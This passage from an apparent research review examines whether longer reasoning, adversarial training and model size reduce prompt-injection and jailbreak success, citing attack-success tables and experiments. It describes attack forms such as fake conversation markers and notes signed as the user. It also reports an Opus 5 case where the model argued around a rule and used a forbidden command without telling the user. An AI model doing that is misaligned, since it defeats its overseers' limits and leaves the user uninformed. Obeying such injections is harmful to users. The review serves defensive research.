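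On this curve, going from 100 to 200 tokens lowers the ASR of prompt injection by 5.5 points and uses an extra 6.4 TFLOP. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens lowers it by 4.6 points and uses an extra 512 TFLOP. Each percentage point of reduction therefore takes almost 100 times as much compute at the top of the range as at the bottom. Cutting the ASR to 5% would take about 3.7 million tokens per query. That is so far outside the tested range that the figure is useful only as a warning against relying on reasoning alone.

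The estimate uses only the two ends of the range, so the last few thousand tokens may add nothing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the reasoning budget over a similar range for two other models with 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. If robustness to prompt injection follows the same pattern, a developer could get the full benefit with at least a quarter less compute.

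For a query with a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, raising the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increases the developer's compute per query about 15-fold. An attacker who plants injections on web pages would then need an average of 4 attempts per success instead of 1.5, or 2.6 times as many. This attacker doesn't pay for the reasoning, because it runs on the developer's chips.

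That is a poor use of compute if robustness is the only aim, but a better one if the same reasoning also improves the answers. The estimate also comes from a fixed attack on one model. Neither study reports an offense-defense slope for reasoning, so it can't be compared directly with adversarial training, where the slopes were below 1. The o1 models probably gained more robustness per unit of compute on tasks where the ASR fell almost to zero, but calculating this would require token counts and model sizes that OpenAI has not published.

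## Do current models resist attacks better when they reason longer?

Longer reasoning sometimes helps current models resist attacks, but not reliably. When researchers compare the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning usually makes prompt injection less successful in coding tasks. In computer use and web browsing, it has raised the attack success rate (ASR) about as often as it has lowered it. One independent study found that it doubled the ASR of an attack on a banking agent. The earlier experiments on o1 and small open models had more favourable results, but their injections were mostly fixed or obvious.

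### Claude with and without thinking

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Users can switch many Claude models between a standard mode, which answers quickly, and extended thinking, in which the model reasons before answering. Anthropic reports prompt injection results in both modes for coding, computer use and browser use. In coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts per scenario. In browser use, Anthropic plants injections in web pages and allows ten attempts per scenario. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

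The table gives the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded, first without thinking and then with it, on models without extra safeguards. The first three rows come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5 (July 2026), except the coding figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic corrected in September. The tests changed between cards, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable.

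| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% → 18.3% | 19.0% → 41.8% | 16.2% → 20.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% → 0.3% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 20.0% → 17.8% | 0.5% → 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 17.4% → 7.0% | 6.2% → 7.1% | 17.8% → 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.15% → 0.30% | – | 1.0% → 0.9% |
| Opus 5 | 3.6% → 2.7% | – | 4.3% → 3.7% |

Thinking lowered the ASR in nine of the 16 comparisons and raised it in six. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, but two of those for Opus 4.8 are large. In coding, thinking cut the number of scenarios the attacker broke from 38 of 40 to 23. In browser use, it raised the number from 60 of 129 to 81. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, so thinking seems to have made the model more robust in coding and less robust in browser use. With thinking, the attacker needed about 14 attempts per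 success in coding, up from 6, and about 3 in browser use, down from 6.

The gain from thinking for Opus 4.5 in coding could be due to chance. Anthropic's November 2025 system card reports an ASR within 200 attempts of 17.5% without thinking and 10.0% with it. These percentages would match successful attacks in 7 and 4 scenarios out of 40, the number in Anthropic's later coding tests. Even if thinking protected three scenarios and exposed none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

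In computer use, thinking did little to stop an attacker with many attempts. Against Opus 4.6 with thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the Shade attacker broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Without thinking, the figures were 20.0% and 85.7%. The scenario percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, which would mean Shade broke 11 with thinking and 12 without. Anthropic expects real attacks to succeed less often, because the test uses simplified scenarios and an attacker optimised against Claude.

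Whether thinking helps can depend on the attacker. In computer use, thinking halved Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt ASR against an older version of Shade, from 28.4% to 14.2%, but more than doubled it against a newer, stronger version, from 19.0% to 41.8%. Anthropic had asked for the new version because the old one never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking. The new attacks may therefore work better against models that think, which would also explain why they succeeded less often than the old ones against Sonnet 4.5 without thinking. Anthropic does not report testing this.

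### The reversal on Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack with or without thinking, and it resisted attacks in computer and browser use slightly better with thinking. But on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, thinking raised the attack success rate within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. This benchmark uses Gray Swan competition attacks that had worked on several models.

Anthropic couldn't investigate the cause because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's replies private. Anthropic saw no such reversal in its other tests of Opus 4.6 and did not treat the result as evidence of a general problem. The benchmark's small size supports that caution, since it has only 19 scenarios and a gap of 6.9 percentage points is equivalent to little more than one of them.

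Anthropic's tables only partly support its statement that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust to prompt injection. In the same card as that statement, thinking raised the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, and for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in browser use. The two browser differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Opus 4.8 later showed the same pattern much more strongly.

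### Runs with the wrong label

Some published comparisons of models with and without thinking had thinking enabled in both conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan's earlier "without thinking" runs on Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how much to reason. Anthropic's API had begun enabling thinking by default, and Gray Swan had not turned it off. The table above therefore omits the July computer-use results for these models.

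The mistake shows how much two runs can differ even when the model can think in both. In July, Anthropic reported that computer-use attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 2.25% of attempts with thinking and 6.04% without. The attacker broke 4 of 14 scenarios in one run and 7 in the other. Because the model could in fact think in both runs, the gap must come from chance or from a difference in how much it thought, though readers could easily have taken it as strong evidence that thinking helps.

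After the correction, thinking made little difference in coding. The attacker broke 27 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5 with thinking and 29 without. On Sonnet 5, it broke 7 with thinking and 4 without.

The Opus 5 result is also harder to interpret because the September tests included fallbacks, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier detects a cyber or biology risk. Opus 5's coding ASR per attempt with thinking was 0.56% in July but 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack in coding, especially without thinking, so some of the gap between Opus 5's results with and without thinking may come from Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic found on a separate benchmark of fixed attacks that fallbacks did not make Fable 5.1 less robust.

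### What the gain costs, and what safeguards add

The prompt injection tables give no token counts, so robustness per FLOP can't be calculated, but we can still estimate how much reasoning the best result would justify. That result was in coding, where thinking made an attacker on Opus 4.8 use about 2.5 times as many attempts per success. For a query with a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, 1,500 reasoning tokens would increase the developer's compute by the same factor. A coding agent reads far more text, so it could reason for longer before its compute grew by a larger factor than the attacker's effort. In browser use, thinking made the same model easier to attack.

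Safeguards outside the model often lowered the ASR more than thinking did. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the material an agent receives and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. For Opus 4.8 in coding, thinking alone lowered the ASR per attempt from 17.4% to 7.0%, probes alone lowered it to 4.1%, and both together lowered it to 2.1%. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, safeguards lowered the ASR from 20.0% to 10.0%, and adding thinking to them lowered it only slightly further, to 9.7%.

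In browser use, safeguards nearly eliminated the added risk from thinking. With probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in each mode, with and without thinking. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports success rates from an earlier card of 0.5% with thinking and zero without. Anthropic has since said that these attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7 and were reused on later models. An attacker who adapted to the safeguards might succeed more often.

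### A large effect in the wrong direction

Independent tests of Qwen-Flash, a small commercial model from Alibaba, show a much clearer pattern. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the model on AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent uses tools to do everyday tasks while reading material that contains injections. They tried four attacks in four settings. The simplest attack is a note that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. The other three imitate the markers that separate the user's messages from the rest of the conversation.

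The table gives the share of test cases in which the injection worked, first without thinking and then with it.

| Attack | Office work | Travel | Slack | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note signed as the user | 11.7% → 15.6% | 27.1% → 44.3% | 46.7% → 71.4% | 33.3% → 66.0% |
| Fake conversation | 27.9% → 33.1% | 29.3% → 68.6% | 23.8% → 81.9% | 42.4% → 80.6% |
| Markers from an open model | 39.6% → 53.3% | 77.1% → 86.4% | 90.5% → 84.8% | 57.6% → 79.9% |
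| Optimised markers | 55.8% → 67.5% | 87.1% → 98.6% | 100% → 96.2% | 75.7% → 91.7% |

Thinking raised the attack success rate (ASR) in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the average increase across all 16 was 18 percentage points. The two exceptions were small and occurred where the ASR was already above 90%. In banking, the figures for the simplest attack are consistent with a rise from 48 to 95 hijacks in 144 test cases, which is far too large to be due to chance.

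The study tested thinking on only one model, so it can't show that reasoning harms most models. But its result fits what Hoang and colleagues found for Qwen 3.6 35B, another model in the same family, which became easier to jailbreak when they turned reasoning on.

In a smaller study, reasoning appeared to reduce successful attacks in the first round but not in the second, so the first result is unreliable. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) tested Sarvam-105B on four scenarios, each in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of the two. Five of 12 attacks succeeded without reasoning, compared with one of 11 with it. In a preregistered second round on four new scenarios, two of 12 attacks succeeded without reasoning and three of 12 with it.

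### Why might reasoning help the attacker?

Deng and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model better at carrying out complex injected tasks but not at detecting them. In an AgentDojo test, an agent counts as robust if it attempts an injected bank transfer but gets it wrong. Thinking may help it complete the transfer. Similarly, o1 models needed some reasoning before they could follow the instruction to multiply an answer by seven. If this explanation is right, turning thinking off would protect users partly by making the agent less capable.

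Results for other models give some support for this. Under the optimised attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average ASR of 39%, while the other seven models were all above 78%. Deng and colleagues attribute its resistance partly to a limited ability to follow complicated instructions. But if competence were the main limit, thinking should help the attacker most on the hardest tasks. The researchers describe office work as the most complex setting, yet the ASR rose by an average of only 9 points there, compared with 27 in banking. Competence also can't explain why thinking made Opus 4.8 more robust in coding.

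One way to test the explanation is to give the model the attacker's instruction through a trusted channel. If the model can't carry out the task even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence of robustness. Madhusudhanan included this control, and the model followed the instruction in 23 of 24 cases. Lack of ability therefore can't explain why most injections failed in that study. But the tasks required only a short, exact answer, so the result is weak evidence about agents that must complete several steps.

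The form of the attack may matter more. Three of the four attacks on Qwen-Flash imitate the structure of a conversation, so the model may treat the attacker's text as a real message from the user. If so, it fails the first of Zaremba and colleagues' four conditions, which is to separate the parts of the input. Reasoning more carefully about what the user wants will then only make it follow the wrong instructions more closely. This would help explain why OpenAI's clearly tagged arithmetic tests gave such different results. It doesn't explain the rise for the note signed as the user, unless the signature had a similar effect.

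A model can also recognise an injection while reasoning and still decide to obey it, despite the rule against doing so. Madhusudhanan read the visible reasoning in 20 attacked runs of Sarvam-105B and found that the model noticed the injection in all of them. In the 17 runs where the attack failed, the model stated that it would ignore the injection. In two of the three runs where the attack succeeded, the model recognised the text as untrusted and then stated that it would follow it.

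Anthropic describes a related failure by Opus 5 that involved no attacker. The model was told not to fetch web pages with a particular command. In its reasoning, it first called the rule unambiguous, then argued that a strict reading would be absurd, and finally used the command without telling the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The case shows that a model can reason itself into breaking a clear rule, but not how often this happens under attack. The written reasoning also may not reflect what caused the action.

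Some comparisons can't show whether thinking helps or hurts. Shade never broke Opus 4.6 in coding, so thinking had nothing to improve. If that test had 40 scenarios, zero failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the attacker breaking up to 7% of similar scenarios. With 200 attempts, Shade broke 13 of 14 computer-use scenarios on Sonnet 4.5, both with and without thinking. Thinking had made each attack more likely to work, but this was visible only in the single-attempt rates.

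### An on/off switch is not an effort sweep

Testing a model with thinking on and off can show whether some reasoning is better than none, but not whether more reasoning keeps helping. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, most of the protection against a jailbreak came from the first few hundred reasoning tokens, which comparing only no reasoning with the longest setting would have missed.

Claude models have an effort setting that could provide the missing data points. On Opus 4.6, it has four levels, from low to max. But the prompt injection tables for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 compare only thinking on and off, so they can't show whether a developer already using thinking should pay for more of it.

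Effort is also a less precise control than Wu and colleagues' fixed budgets. Anthropic explains that on Opus 4.5, effort affects all the tokens the model uses, including those for tool calls. On Opus 4.6, it also affects how often the model thinks. An agent at low effort might open fewer web pages and so see fewer injections. Its ASR would then fall even if it were no better at resisting them. A fair sweep should count only the injections the agent saw, as Anthropic did in its February browser test, and record how many tokens the agent used.

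Such sweeps are becoming more important because developers can't turn reasoning off in some newer models and can only choose how much to use. This is why Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with thinking on, and why Deng and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a minimal reasoning budget in tests where most other models used none.

Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, in the simulated shops, but those tests included no attacker. According to VentureBeat, the prompt injection tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 cover only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Even if OpenAI ran those tests at several effort levels, the results would be weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

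The benefit of extra effort may level off or reverse. Outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it sometimes overthought and performed worse at higher effort. Internal users saw it repeatedly reconsider its answers and recheck work it had already verified. These reports concern ordinary tasks, so only attacking the model at a range of effort levels could show whether its robustness also declines.

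## Do the gains from the three methods add up?

Combining two methods usually protects a model better than either does alone, but the extra gain varies widely. In some experiments, adversarial training makes longer reasoning more useful, while in others the two prevent many of the same failures. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that vary two of the three methods at a time.

### What it means for gains to stack

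Suppose an attacker with one attempt succeeds 40% of the time against an undefended model. Adversarial training alone cuts this attack success rate (ASR) to 10%, and longer reasoning alone cuts it to 20%. The two defences stack if together they bring the ASR below 10%, the rate for the better one alone.

If the gains are independent, reasoning halves whatever ASR is left after training, just as it halved the original 40%:

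$$\rho_{\text{both}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{training}} \times \rho_{\text{reasoning}}}{\rho_{\text{neither}}} = \frac{10\% \times 20\%}{40\%} = 5\%.$$

An ASR of 10% would mean full overlap, with reasoning stopping only attacks that the trained model already resists. An ASR between 5% and 10% would mean partial overlap, and one below 5% would mean that the defences reinforce each other. An ASR above 10% would mean that reasoning had weakened the trained model.

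Even independent gains shrink when measured in percentage points. Reasoning lowers the undefended model's ASR by 20 points but the trained model's by only 5, so each point takes four times as much reasoning compute for the trained model. For an attacker who keeps trying, however, reasoning doubles the average number of attempts per success in both cases, from 2.5 to 5 without training and from 10 to 20 with it.

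Multiplying odds instead of rates also changes the prediction, from 5% to 4%, so a small departure from the formula is weak evidence that the methods overlap or reinforce each other.

### Why reasoning might need a robust model

McDonald and colleagues predict that training and reasoning reinforce each other. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that extra inference compute helps more when the training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A security specification can protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions while processing an attacked input. Adversarial training makes such inputs more familiar, so the model may be able to apply rules it learned on ordinary inputs.

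One of their examples uses an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. A model without adversarial training described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. A model with heavy adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort. Reasoning could not recover what the first description left out, though a model that can view the image while reasoning might do better.

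The hypothesis also fits the o1 results. Reasoning helped far more against text attacks, most of which used ordinary language, than against images with altered pixels.

### More attack steps for trained models

The main test compares three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a small vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. The lightly trained version had some adversarial fine-tuning, but only of the image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model. The heavily trained version had adversarial training both when its encoder was first trained on web images and when the whole model was trained to follow instructions.

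The researchers asked the model for a one-word answer, such as the shape of a soccer ball, while a white-box PGD attack altered the image's pixels to make the model answer "Cube". They added inference compute by lengthening the prompt, without any extra reasoning. In the prompt, they told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, then stated up to five times that a round soccer ball was sitting in the grass.

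The table shows how many PGD steps the attack needed, averaged over questions about the shape, colour and texture of four images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 64 lets the attacker change each value by up to a quarter of the full range.

| Adversarial training | Pixel limit | No added text | Stated once | Stated five times | Overall increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 1.2-fold |
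| Light | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 1.4-fold |
| None | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 1.2-fold |
| Light | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.4-fold |
| Heavy | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 2.5-fold |

At the smaller limit, the attack never broke the heavily trained model within the 100 steps allowed. If the gains were independent, the number of steps the attack needed would have grown by the same factor for every model. But the factor was about twice as large for the heavily trained model as for the original, so the gains reinforced each other.

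When McDonald and colleagues reworded the question, the result for the heavily trained model held up, with a rise from 13.8 steps to 61.1, but the order of the other two models changed. At the larger limit, the added text raised the steps 1.6-fold for the untrained model and 1.1-fold for the lightly trained one.

McDonald and colleagues also argue that the lightly trained model benefits more under a smaller pixel limit, because the attacked images are then closer to its training data. The model gained 8.4 steps at the smaller limit and 2.5 at the larger one, but the proportional gains were similar, at 45% and 37%.

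The bigger problem is that about two thirds of the heavily trained model's gain came from adding the instruction and the sentence once. Repeating the sentence four more times, which is the part that resembles scaling, raised the number of steps by only a quarter. The sentence also contains the correct answer, which a developer who needed to ask the model would not have. The test therefore measures how strongly a true statement outweighs a doctored image in the model's answer.

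Some of the gain may come from adding any text, whether or not it is relevant. In a control on a single image, random tokens raised the heavily trained model's resistance 1.8-fold, from 15.5 steps to 27.5, though this is far less than the relevant sentence achieved across all the images.

In a related test, researchers put a written insult in an image and told the three models to ignore any text there. The instruction made the attack much harder only on the heavily trained model, and only when the researchers had written the start of the model's answer. Without that prewritten start, the instruction protected none of the three models.

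### More robustness, or just better eyesight?

Another experiment tested real reasoning on the 200 Attack-Bard photographs that o1 had struggled with. The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels, either directly or after writing a description of the image. The table gives their accuracy on the original and attacked photographs.

| Adversarial training | Original, direct | Original, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
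|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Without adversarial training, the model's error rate on attacked images was 62%. Reasoning alone cut it to 55.5%, heavy adversarial training alone cut it to 38%, and the two together cut it to 27%. Under the stacking formula, independent gains would have given 34%, so the two methods again reinforced each other.

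Results on the original photographs suggest a simpler explanation. The attack did not lower the heavily trained model's accuracy, which was 62% on both sets when it answered directly. Reasoning raised its accuracy by about the same amount on both, so it improved the model's recognition of images in general. The lightly trained model lost 5.5 points to the attack with or without reasoning. For the untrained model, reasoning increased the loss from 31.5 points to 37.5.

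Reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the damage from the attack in any of the three models. Adversarial training removed most of the damage and let the model keep the usual benefit of reasoning. That benefit is still useful because users care about final accuracy, but these results give developers no reason to expect reasoning to repair weaknesses that training has left.

The difference in gains could also be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant benefit on attacked images for the two trained models but not for the untrained one. They do not test whether the gains differ. The heavily trained model gained 4.5 points more than the untrained one, and the published significance levels imply a standard error of roughly 5 points for that difference.

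### A reasoning model with a tougher encoder

The most realistic test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images and used budget forcing to set the length of its reasoning. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens improved the model's performance on Attack-Bard significantly with the fine-tuned encoder, but only a little with the original one. The fine-tuning was light, at 4,500 batches of 24 images with two PGD steps each.

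In one example, the correct label was "weevil", a beetle with a long snout. The fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model's answer was wrong.

Results from other versions of the same model suggest that the gains overlap. Versions trained on smaller pixel changes recognised more attacked images with a single reasoning token but gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gains available from reasoning. These versions also lost more accuracy on ordinary images, so damage to their general vision is another possible cause. Either way, a model that starts out more robust does not always gain more from reasoning.

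It is also unclear how much of the successful model's gain was specific to attacks. McDonald and colleagues report its accuracy on the original photographs only with one reasoning token, so we can't make the comparison that explained the LLaVA results.

Larger models did not benefit from reasoning in the same way. On attacked images, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 27.0% to 27.5% and that of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13.0% to 18.0%. On the original images, it added 5 and 10.5 points. Size therefore did not substitute for adversarial training. These models chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not comparable with LLaVA's. The researchers also did not train robust versions of them.

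McDonald and colleagues advise developers to combine defences at training and inference time for a "synergistic benefit". Using both is sound advice for images, where the model with both had the highest accuracy under attack, but the evidence for synergy is much weaker.

### Training and reasoning in text models

Experiments on text mostly use safety fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed examples instead of searching for new attacks. Safety fine-tuning can still resemble adversarial training. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training set of 40,000 prompts with safe, reasoned answers. About 9,300 of the prompts are harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques, so training on the set includes adversarial training with static attacks.

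In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these prompts to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They rewarded it for replying safely and for using the requested number of reasoning tokens, then tested it on 60 harmful requests with 512 to 3,600 reasoning tokens. The trained model was safer than the original and still became safer as it reasoned for longer, so the two gains did not overlap completely. The paper shows the comparison only as curves on a chart, so it is hard to say whether the gains were independent.

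Training can also work mainly by teaching the model how to reason about safety. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They collected its reasoning and refusal, discarded unsafe replies and trained the model on the rest. They scored the results by averaging three rates of harmful answers and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so a lower score is better.

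On a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 family, this training lowered the score from 43.7% to 29.5%. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in the training data, the score was 44.4%, no better than before training. On an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning eliminated about three quarters of the benefit. The smallest Qwen3 model, however, scored slightly better without the reasoning (27.0%) than with it (29.6%).

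Jiang and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on direct answers from GPT-3.5, with no reasoning, raised its share of safe replies to harmful requests from 36% to 95%. Training on reasoned answers raised the share only to 53%. But the direct answers also cut the model's score on a coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%, while the reasoned answers left the score unchanged.

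Jiang and colleagues removed the reasoning from examples with harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Lee and colleagues removed it only for harmful prompts, so their model had to learn to switch between reasoning and answering directly, which they suspect disrupted its usual reasoning. Training a model to answer without reasoning may make it much safer, but the model then does little reasoning that could be lengthened at inference time.

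The gains look closer to independent in results for a commercial model, although these combine reasoning with a separate safeguard instead of adversarial training. In the coding tests on Opus 4.8, if the gains were independent, using both thinking and Anthropic's probes would give an ASR per attempt of 1.6%. Anthropic measured 2.1%.

The benefit of other uses of inference compute also depends on the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested paraphrasing, in which software rewords each prompt before the model answers it. This cut the ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the ASR was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it. The Mistral figures are provisional, but the two models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

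### Model size and training

In Howe and colleagues' classifiers, larger models remained more robust than smaller ones through adversarial training, but their advantage did not grow, as we would expect if the gains from scale and adversarial training were independent. The two gains reinforced each other somewhat when the attack string moved slightly away from the end of the prompt, because larger models retained more of the protection from adversarial training.

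In Lee and colleagues' results for chat models, size and training reinforced each other more strongly, but only for some kinds of training. They tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on HarmBench requests, with one reply per request. The table gives the share of harmful replies from the smallest and largest models. The last column gives the share expected for the largest model under the stacking formula if the gains from size and training were independent.

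| Training | 0.6B parameters | 8B parameters | 8B if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 35.1% | – |
| The model's own reasoned refusals (ThinkSafe) | 40.4% | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| 1,000 reasoned examples from a larger model (STAR-1) | 56.6% | 24.4% | 29.0% |
| Refusals with a fixed, minimal thought (DirectRefusal) | 43.9% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| SafeChain | 58.6% | 41.2% | 30.0% |

With ThinkSafe, the larger model gave fewer than half as many harmful replies as expected if the gains from model size and ThinkSafe were independent. The same happened on jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set, where the rate was 7.4% instead of the expected 27.6%. The two gains reinforced each other mostly between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and were close to independent from 4 to 8 billion.

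ThinkSafe may help larger models more because each model writes its own training data. A larger model can probably recognise more kinds of harm and explain its refusals better, so it learns from better examples. Part of the effect may also come from the grader, because Lee and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, both to filter the training data and to score the results.

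SafeChain reduced harmful replies from the small model but increased them from the large one, which had been safer before. Its example answers came from another model, and training the large model to imitate them may have replaced better behavior it had already learned. Developers therefore can't assume that training that makes a small model safer will do the same for a large one.

### Model size and reasoning length

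Jiang and colleagues varied both model size and reasoning length across six DeepSeek R1 models. They let each model reason as usual, prevented it from reasoning, or forced it to continue until it had tried to stop ten times or reached 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of unsafe replies to 310 plain harmful requests and 250 jailbreak prompts, with one reply to each.

| Parameters | Built from | Harmful requests: none / usual / longer | Jailbreaks: none / usual / longer |
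|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 4.8% / 80.8% / 69.0% | 7.2% / 51.2% / 38.8% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 0.3% / 63.6% / 57.8% | 10.8% / 50.4% / 48.0% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 0.3% / 53.4% / 38.7% | 3.2% / 51.2% / 48.0% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 0.3% / 57.2% / 26.8% | 2.4% / 45.2% / 42.4% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 0.3% / 49.5% / 23.6% | 1.2% / 42.8% / 41.2% |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 Instruct | 0.3% / 44.7% / 13.1% | 1.2% / 32.8% / 26.4% |

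Size and longer reasoning seem to reinforce each other on plain requests. If their gains were independent, the smallest model's results would imply 38.2% unsafe replies for the largest model with longer reasoning, but the actual figure was 13.1%. For jailbreaks, the same calculation gives 24.9% and the actual figure was 26.4%, so the gains were roughly independent.

But Jiang and colleagues point out that the models differ in more than size, because the 70B model's parent had already gone through thorough safety training. The 14B and 32B models are a fairer comparison, since both come from Qwen2.5. If size and longer reasoning had independent effects, the 32B model's result with longer reasoning would be 23.2% on plain requests, and the actual result was 23.6%. The reinforcement seen across the whole range may therefore come mostly from earlier safety training rather than size.

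Skipping reasoning was the safest option. On jailbreaks, the 70B model gave unsafe replies 1.2% of the time without reasoning, compared with 26.4% after the longest reasoning. Lengthening the reasoning reversed only a little of the increase in unsafe replies that reasoning had caused. The scoring exaggerates the gap between reasoning and no reasoning, because it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. When Jiang and colleagues scored the two parts separately, 22% of replies to plain harmful requests combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer.

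Each reasoning token also takes more compute on a larger model. By the formula $2NT$, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 30 TFLOP on the 1.5B model and 1,400 on the 70B model. Adversarial training adds no compute per token, so it is the easiest of the three methods to combine with either of the others.

### All three together

No public experiment seems to vary model size, adversarial training and reasoning length together and measure how they interact. Wu and colleagues come closest. Their tests include two models from the DeepSeek R1 family, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each with and without STAR-1 safety training, at several reasoning budgets. But they plot the results without analysing the combinations, and the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller. STAR-1 is also safety fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and, unlike adversarial training, doesn't search for attacks.

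A basic test of all three methods combined would need only a small and a large model, each with and without adversarial training. Running these four models at a short and a long reasoning budget would give eight conditions. Researchers would have to search for new attacks in every condition, because attacks found on the weakest model would make the others look more robust than they are. They would also need each model's accuracy without an attack, to distinguish added robustness from a general improvement in accuracy.

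## When is it cheaper to train robustness in than to reason about every query?

Adversarial training takes less total compute than extra reasoning once the model has answered enough queries. This can take a few thousand queries or several billion, depending on how much training the model needs and how many reasoning tokens the training saves per query. The comparison only makes sense if both methods make the model equally robust, which experiments have rarely tested.

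### The break-even volume

Suppose a developer can bring a model's attack success rate (ASR) down to a target in two ways. Adversarial training takes $C_{\text{adv}}$ FLOPs once, while reasoning takes $R$ extra tokens on every query. For a model with $N$ parameters, the extra reasoning uses about $2NR$ FLOPs per query, or $2NRQ$ over $Q$ queries. Setting this equal to the training compute gives the break-even volume:

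$$Q^* = \frac{C_{\text{adv}}}{2NR}.$$

Training takes less compute than reasoning only when the number of queries exceeds $Q^*$. $R$ includes only the tokens that training would save. If the untrained model needs 2,500 reasoning tokens to reach the target and the trained one still needs 500, $R$ is 2,000.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for two models of equal quality, where one takes more compute to train and less to run. Developers already use extra compute in training to save compute in ordinary use. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would have made better use of a fixed training budget, but a small model uses less compute for every token it generates.

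### A small classifier and a large assistant

The largest Pythia model has 11.6 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens in pre-training. Adversarial training with 0.001% of its pre-training compute, about $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, cut the ASR of one attack on the Spam task from 50% to under 10%. If that training saved 2,000 reasoning tokens per query, the break-even volume would be

$$Q^* = \frac{2.1 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times (11.6 \times 10^{9}) \times 2{,}000} \approx 4{,}500 \text{ queries}.$$

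The spam filter of a large company could pass that in a morning. The model's size makes no difference to this result. If adversarial training takes a fraction $f$ of the compute for pre-training on $D$ tokens, $N$ cancels:

$$Q^* = \frac{f \times 6ND}{2NR} = \frac{3fD}{R}.$$

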